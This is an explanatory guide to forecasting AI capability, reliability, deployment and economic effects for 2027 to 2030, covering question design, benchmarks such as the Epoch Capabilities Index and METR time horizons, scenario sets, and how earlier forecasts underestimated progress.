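# How to build a realistic forecast of AI capability and deployment for 2027 to 2030

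## What the forecast has to cover and where AI stood in late 2026

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of dated statements, each with a probability, about what AI systems will be able to do and how much people will use them. Governments use these forecasts to time new laws, companies to decide whom to hire, and AI developers to plan safety work for systems that do not exist yet. Such forecasts cover general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, images and code, and a single model can then draft a contract or write a program.

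The question "How good will AI be in 2029?" is too vague to forecast because it combines at least four quantities that change at different rates.

### The four things to predict

Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Reliability on real work is how often it does a job correctly when nobody has prepared the job for it, for example when the instructions are vague and many of the relevant files are out of date. Deployment is the use of the system in ordinary work by people and firms who rely on the results. Last are the effects on output and jobs, meaning whether the economy produces more or better goods and services and whether firms employ more or fewer people.

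Coding agents show how far capability can differ from deployment. A coding agent is an AI model with software that lets it read files, run programs and change code over many steps without a person typing each one. One example of what these agents could do by late 2026 is a prototype operating system, which an Anthropic engineer asked the model Claude Fable 5.2 to build from an empty folder. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and that the result boots on a laptop. Anthropic chose this demonstration, so it shows that the feat is possible but not how often it would succeed.

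Test scores are better for that purpose, though they depend heavily on the set-up. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the new model scored 12.8% on the coding test SWE-sweep with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory) and 39.0% with Google's own. A forecast that some model will pass 30% on that test could therefore be true with one harness and false with another.

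Reliability lagged behind capability. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Among successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once (Fortune, 2026). Two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims record scores on tests of multistep professional work and scientific work, along with cleaner code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and most were negative. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its daily work, complained that Astra stopped too soon when asked to code something from start to finish. Other users loved it, including one who said it finished a mathematics project that had occupied him and another model for two months. TechRadar's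 article on Anthropic's launch, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, quotes a Shopify engineer who trusts Fable 5.2 to complete work with little intervention. These reports don't give a failure rate, but they show that it is hard to infer reliability from leaderboard scores alone.

Deployment was already very high inside the AI companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market listing documents, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Even there, according to Fortune, a few people ran many agents and most used them sparingly. These firms build the tools, employ people who like them and don't pay retail prices, so their figures can't be taken as typical of a bank's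 software department.

Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% over the year to September 2026, though by the end of that period Claude was writing nearly all the company's code. Someone who had correctly predicted the 90% figure and inferred that staff would shrink would have been badly wrong about employment, at least at this firm over this period. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million, but most of that increase probably reflects customer demand for Claude rather than a productivity gain from coding agents.

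Fast growth can also start from a very small base. In a late November 2026 roundup, thezvi describes an 80-fold increase over three months in agentic commerce, or shopping done by AI agents for people, from a base so small that the increase was not noticeable in the wider economy.

The four do not always arrive in the order given above. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading systems have trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long workflows, yet at least 700 million people use such systems every week. People adopt an unreliable tool much more readily when they can check its answers at a glance.

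### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, one serious factual error, such as an invented court case, gives the whole piece of work a zero on the main measure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, OpenAI advertises a result from a measure that gives partial credit. A model that is usually almost right would do well on that measure and poorly on Harvey LAB-AA's.

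Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models score near 100%, because they no longer separate those models and their trend lines flatten even if AI keeps improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is meant to avoid this problem. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using overlapping results to infer how hard each benchmark is. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a ten-point gain to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch refits all the scores whenever new results come in, which can slightly change an old model's score, so a forecast should name the edition it uses. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, which inflates both those benchmark scores and the index.

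A narrow agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step job within one kind of work, such as coding or customer support. A subtask is a separable part of a job. A financial analyst's subtasks include finding the right figures in a stack of source files and defending the valuation to a client, and an agent may take over the first subtask years before the second.

Some subtasks are checkable, meaning a program can quickly mark the result right or wrong, but most office work is not. Formal mathematics is the clearest example, because the proof language Lean lets a computer verify every step. Mediasat reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. The thezvi roundup also credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the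 most famous open problems in mathematics, which Anthropic then cut from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

Training compute is the total calculation a developer uses to make a model. Inference is the calculation the finished model performs each time somebody uses it. Developers can improve a model's answers by increasing either. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to "inference-time scaling", which lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Users now control part of this. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, has four thinking levels, and the higher ones cost more.

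So a claim about what AI can do needs to state the budget. OpenAI says Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK adds that Fable ran at its most expensive setting while Astra did not, and that Fable's score covered 113 tasks against Astra's 122. The cost gap would presumably shrink if Fable ran at a cheaper setting, but these figures don't show by how much.

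A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as the horizon, takes to double.

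### Why 2027 to 2030 is its own window

Companies and governments have already settled much of what will happen in 2027 and 2028, so a forecast for 2027 to 2030 has more evidence to draw on than one for 2040, for which there is very little. It has less than a forecast for the next twelve months, which can use models that companies are already testing.

Companies order chips, power and buildings years ahead. Anthropic's filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts the part due before the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion. Spread evenly, that is over $100 billion a year, well above what the company was earning in late 2026, so the company is betting on growth. Contracts don't guarantee working data centres, but they narrow the forecast range for 2027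 and 2028 much more than for 2030. Laws have a similar lead time, since legislators usually set the start date of a new duty when they pass it. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements.

Yet over four years, an ordinary-looking disagreement about the rate of progress can produce very different forecasts. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering). Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. When it launched the index, Epoch also observed that a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, four years at 14 points a year would bring about 11 doublings, multiplying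 the horizon by more than 2,000. Four years at 6 points a year would bring fewer than five doublings, multiplying it by about 28. This calculation is an illustration, not a projection, and the 5-point ratio may well not have held since the launch.

Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths for AI progress without choosing among them. Progress could slow or stall before 2030 because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically because AI helps with AI research.

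### The starting position

Every forecast needs dated starting values, because these numbers become outdated within months. The dates for the models come from the launch reports already named and from Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). The top ECI score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about an older model that also lists the best result of any model. The figure for large customers is Anthropic's own, from its prospectus, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

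| Measure | Value | Date | Source and standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest frontier models | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Gemini 4 Neon | 9, 17 and 18 November 2026 | Mediasat, IBTimes UK, Mediasat; launch dates |
| Best ECI score | 173 | Late 2026 (page undated) | Epoch AI; independent estimate |
| People using leading AI systems weekly | At least 700 million | February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues; independent report |
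| Monthly users of the Gemini app | More than 1 billion | August 2026 | Mediasat; company claim |
| Anthropic's revenue run rate | About $68 billion a year | July to September 2026 | Financial Express; quarterly figure from the company's filing, times four |
| Fortune 500 firms (the largest in the US by revenue) that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 | More than half | Year to 30 September 2026 | Cyprus Mail; company claim |
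| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895.4 billion, about half of it before the end of 2030 | 2 November 2026 | The National; company filing |

Neon is the newest Gemini model but not the strongest. Google reserves the hardest long projects for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it unveiled in late October. The ECI figure has a margin of error of a few points. For o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, Epoch's 90% interval ran from 140.9 to 143.7, so a one-point difference is within the margin of error and can't support a forecast.

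The two user counts do not belong on one curve, because one is a weekly count of people across several products, the other is a monthly count for a single app, and they are six months apart. The customer row also doesn't show how widely each company uses Claude. A company with 50,000 staff that spends $100,000 a year may have only one department using it.

A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, so it depends heavily on which period is used. Anthropic's revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of about $19 billion. Quarterly revenue then rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, to $16.95 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also notes that the company returned to an operating loss.

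### The order of the work

A forecaster starts by choosing the questions and writing a resolution criterion for each, the rule that will decide whether the forecast came true. The next step is to review earlier forecasts, both those that were too low and those that were too high, because their errors suggest how wide the ranges should be. Projecting capability from measured trends is worthwhile only after these two steps.

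The projection yields test scores. The forecaster has to convert these into reliability on real work, then estimate which subtasks agents could take over and how quickly firms will let them. Chips, electricity, money, law and deliberate pauses then limit the result. Next, the forecaster judges how far AI speeds up AI research, which is probably the hardest step. That speedup affects the capability trend, so revising the estimate means redoing the earlier steps. Finally, the forecaster writes out a few branches, which are alternative courses of events with their own assumptions and probabilities, and scores and revises them as the forecast dates arrive.

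## Choosing the questions and the form of the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters set very different thresholds for it. "AGI by 2027" is therefore too vague to be a forecast, because two people could watch the same events until the end of 2027 and still disagree about whether it came true.

### Turning a claim into a question

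One of the nine open forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is "AGI 2027.", with no definition of AGI. The State of AI Report (2026) has a good rule for its own predictions, which is that each should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The AGI entry has a deadline but no threshold. Another entry predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents, which anyone can check by reading the card companies' rules.

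A usable question needs a date, a measure, a source for the answer and a resolution criterion. The date has to be exact, because "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The resolution criterion also has to cover awkward cases, such as a system that exists but isn't on sale. Here is "AGI by 2027" rewritten in full:

> Before 1 January 2028, will any company sell an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional (by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour? The answer is yes if more than 50% of the LEAP panellists who respond to a survey in the first half of 2028 agree that such a system was on sale before the deadline, and no otherwise. A system that only its developer's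 staff can use does not count. If no LEAP survey includes the question by 30 June 2028, three judges whom the forecaster named in advance decide it by majority vote, using the same wording.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The definition and the 50% rule come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The deadline, the exclusion and the backup judges are additions.

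The rewritten question is clear but not very informative. A single occupation that fails the test makes the answer no, so most forecasters would give a yes a very low probability for 2027 and learn little when the question resolves. The forecast also needs questions whose answers are in real doubt. A good example is LEAP's question about when a model will reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. LEAP also asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and all three medians fell between three and four hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so forecasters on that question started getting useful feedback almost at once.

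Each question should make only one claim. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the editors found no matching ruling and graded the prediction "partial". Five of their ten predictions from that year got the same grade. Separate questions about the order and the ruling would have been easier to grade, though the editors would still have had to decide whether an order that works through lawsuits and funding pressure counts as a ban.

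Whether an event happened is easier to check than what caused it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote measurable definitions for 25 developments that could shape AI. One is that somebody publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model trained with more than 10^27 calculations. That is easy to check if the developer discloses its training compute. Another is that AI raises US unemployment by at least five percentage points above the baseline. Checking that requires an estimate of what unemployment would have been without AI, so whoever writes the question has to specify whose estimate counts.

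Even careful definitions can be inconsistent. The Centre's table defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but a later passage on the same page defines it as at least one year. A forecaster should have someone else read the question and try to find two answers to it.

It also matters whether a question asks for a probability or a share of panellists. An early LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities and later corrected this. Readers discuss the dispute under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate gives rapid progress a probability of zero, but might still expect 20% of panellists to choose "rapid". LEAP's AGI question avoids the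 mistake by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

### How far the definition moves the date

Published dates for AGI, or for something close to it, range from "already here" to the end of the century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. That month, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis estimated that it was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

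The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, has a long-running question on the first "general AI system". A copy of the question's page saved on Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows an estimate from about 1,800 forecasters.

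| Forecaster | Milestone and definition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews survey, October 2026 (Playtech) | AGI: does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training | Already here, according to 22.3% |
| State of AI Report, 2026 (State of AI Report) | AGI: no definition | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 (Tom's Guide) | AGI: no definition in the article | 2028 or 2029 |
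| Metaculus, March 2026 (Longterm Wiki) | First general AI system: one system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car and meets other tests | September 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Portfolio) | High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (50% chance) |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: the definition in the rewritten question, with a panel majority agreeing that it exists | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
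| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 (50% chance) |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey, yet they are 56 years apart. This is strange because occupations are made of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The gap also appeared in the 2023 survey, which gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

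The survey report gives no firm explanation for the large gap, though it suggests that the different definitions and wording may account for part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers revised, argues that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but as Portfolio describes the question, it asked when machines could take over every occupation, not when employers would let them. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of the hardest job they know, while "every task" makes them think of benchmarks, but this is only a guess. Whatever the cause, the surveyed researchers don't seem to have a settled belief about the date, so anyone who cites the survey should give both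 medians.

The survey also has a sampling problem. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the paper says the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used to choose the invitees.

LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the panel's 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different panellists. LEAP also defines the milestone inconsistently. A footnote describes it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, whereas the main text requires the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation.

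Metaculus took the opposite approach and tied its definition to specific tests. An easier version of its question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system to pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), score 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (the US college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to prove this, so even a model that does research mathematics could fail to qualify. But the question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers, who have an obvious interest in the answer. Specific tests reduce arguments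 about meaning, but they can be a poor measure of what people wanted to know.

According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the harder version also requires the robotic ability to assemble a 1:8 scale model car. LEAP excludes physical tasks but has a much stricter standard for office work, which probably helps explain why its date is so much later.

In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. Without a fixed definition of AGI, it's hard to tell how much of the change reflects new evidence about AI and how much reflects a different idea of AGI. According to Tom's Guide, he also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which doesn't make him wrong but is a different purpose from forecasting.

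Better definitions won't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Dates, distributions and conditional forecasts

A single date is easy to remember and compare, but it hides the uncertainty and doesn't show whether it is the forecaster's most likely year or median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had this problem with the title of *AI 2027*, their detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

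The most likely year and the median year can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 55% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 85% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median falls after 2030.

A probability distribution gives all of this information, so it is the best basic form for a forecast of 2027 to 2030. For an event, the forecaster gives the probability that it will have happened by the end of each year. For a quantity such as the time horizon, it's usually easier to fix a date and give a range of values that has, say, an 80% chance of containing the result.

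Distributions mislead when people reduce them to one number without saying how. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the harder Metaculus question, showed an expected date of 2036, while the Metaculus median was 2032. The two figures may come from different months, but an average also gives more weight to very late dates than a median does. If AI research either speeds up enormously or stalls, the median may also fall on a middling outcome that hardly anyone expects.

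A conditional forecast estimates how likely an event is if something else happens first. Sarma and colleagues recommend this form because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official judge whether a policy would change that probability. Conditional forecasts also show the assumptions behind an overall probability. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance with enough electricity and a 20% chance without it, and puts the chance of enough electricity at 70%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. Someone who disagrees can then say which number they would change.

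People can easily mistake the condition in a conditional forecast for a cause of the outcome. For example, serious AI accidents might be more likely in years when governments pass emergency AI laws, because accidents prompt the laws. Also, if the condition never occurs, nobody can check the forecast.

### Detailed stories

*AI 2027* shows that a forecast written as a story can do things a table of probabilities can't. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on trend projections, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act out a crisis) and feedback from more than 100 people. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the material in an engaging style.

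Working period by period forces the writer to make events fit together. For example, a company can't run a million agents in March if the data centre they need opens in June. The authors say that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Their dated predictions also let others check who was right.

A vivid story seems more likely than it is. Detail makes a story easier to imagine, but every added detail also has to come true. Suppose a story has agents completing week-long coding projects by the end of 2027, AI companies then having them run most experiments, and research then moving twice as fast. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, chance of coming true. With ten such steps, the chance falls below 3%.

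The ending can still be likely. If the later steps almost follow from the first, at 95% each, the three-step story has a 63% chance. Many other stories could also reach the same ending, and its probability is the sum over all of them. It is a mistake to estimate that probability from the plausibility of one story, or to reject the ending because one detail is wrong.

*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises. It includes the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome. If progress in 2026 and 2027 differs from the shared opening, neither ending covers what follows.

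### Sets of scenarios

Scenario sets are meant to cover more of the range of possible outcomes. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress, using expert views and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and rapidly accelerates in Take-Off.

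The Government Office for Science developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The office picked five uncertainties that were both important and hard to predict, such as capability and safety, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. The team removed those that were implausible or didn't make sense together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the June 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, which made six uncertainties.

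The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also offers five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer dominates. The Centre cut its list of 25 developments to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 2^9, or 512, combinations. It then discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out the combination of powerful open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy.

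The number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work, so its scenarios don't imply a 40% chance of a slowdown, 40% of continued progress and 20% of take-off. It also leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test policies against each future.

A ministry can test whether its retraining scheme would survive both Slow Burn and Take-Off without deciding which is likelier. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, where staff prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But when the ministry decides how much to spend on each preparation, it relies on probabilities, whether or not it writes them down.

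A set of scenarios without probabilities also can't be scored. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to include elements of each, so almost any outcome would fit. To turn such a set into a forecast, someone has to define branches that don't overlap and together cover every possible outcome, then assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. For example, the branches could be average growth to the end of 2030 in the top Epoch Capabilities Index score of less than 8 points a year, 8 to 20 points, and more than 20. Each branch can then have its own distributions for deployment and jobs, and a short story if readers need help picturing it.

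## Where past forecasts of AI were too slow

To put probabilities on branches like these, a forecaster needs to know which way earlier forecasts went wrong. Between 2021 and 2026, most numerical forecasts of AI capability were too low, including those by paid professionals and by people who work on AI.

### Early misses on mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters expected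 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of their probability distributions. The forecasters did better on video recognition, and they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model.

The MATH forecast missed by as much as it did partly because of bad luck. The record score came out on the day the question closed, and a day earlier the forecast would have looked a little too high. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after the question closed.

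In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate technology and other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. All four outcomes came largely from better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The participants also expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

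Some forecasters learned quickly. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, and the June 2023 MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. But Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an older counterexample. It revisits a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that their forecasts were "just right" overall.

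### Misses since 2025

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by group in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he found that he had been too slow as well. Company leaders were the main group that predicted faster progress than occurred.

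Todd sits on the LEAP panel and draws much of his evidence from its questions. One was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In August 2025 Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the top score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so the apparent leap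 of several years came from very few problems. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

The panel was less far off on METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey in April, but before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had nearly reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he considered that prediction on track.

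Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the figure at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Even *AI 2027*, known for its fast timeline, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The companies had also planned for less growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for four times at most. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading developers, by contrast, may prove too high.

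### The open mathematics problem

The widest gap between forecast and outcome may be in research mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

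The size of the error in the 2054 forecast depends on whether the proofs are correct. As of late October, nobody had formally validated the Navier–Stokes solution, and Todd says this could take several years. Claude and Alpoge's reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is easier to check because it is written in Lean, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

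Less famous results have stronger support. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, counts more than a dozen open questions for which AI agents found proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, though that count relies on OpenAI's own claims. The smaller results wouldn't settle the survey question, which is about a famous problem. If either of the two big proofs holds up, the median researcher's forecast, which is less than two years old, was off by 28 years.

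### A survey that was mostly right about benchmarks

Some forecasters did not underestimate progress on the benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast values for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents came through the website's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

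| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% (71.7% after OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
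| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. They also thought OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, which it did. They gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too.

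People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. So a forecaster can't assume that someone with an early AGI date will predict next year's scores better than someone with a late one.

The clearest overestimate in the table is the forecast of public concern. The respondents followed AI closely and may have assumed that other people soon would too.

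### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasts were too slow partly because forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. In early 2025 Todd could see that AI progress had sped up since 2024 but not whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old and new trends. That was reasonable with so little data. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend, and he says his forecasts became more accurate.

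Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected spending on training runs to grow more slowly than Epoch estimated. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts their forecast at 6.4% to 11% a year and Epoch's estimate at 34% to 91%. Over five years, 11% growth multiplies spending by 1.7, while 34% multiplies it by 4.3. Anyone who expects spending to grow that slowly will probably expect slower progress in capability as well.

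Outdated starting values also made forecasts too low. The AI Digest's revenue question gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Underestimating growth was the larger error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting value would still have given only $19.2 billion.

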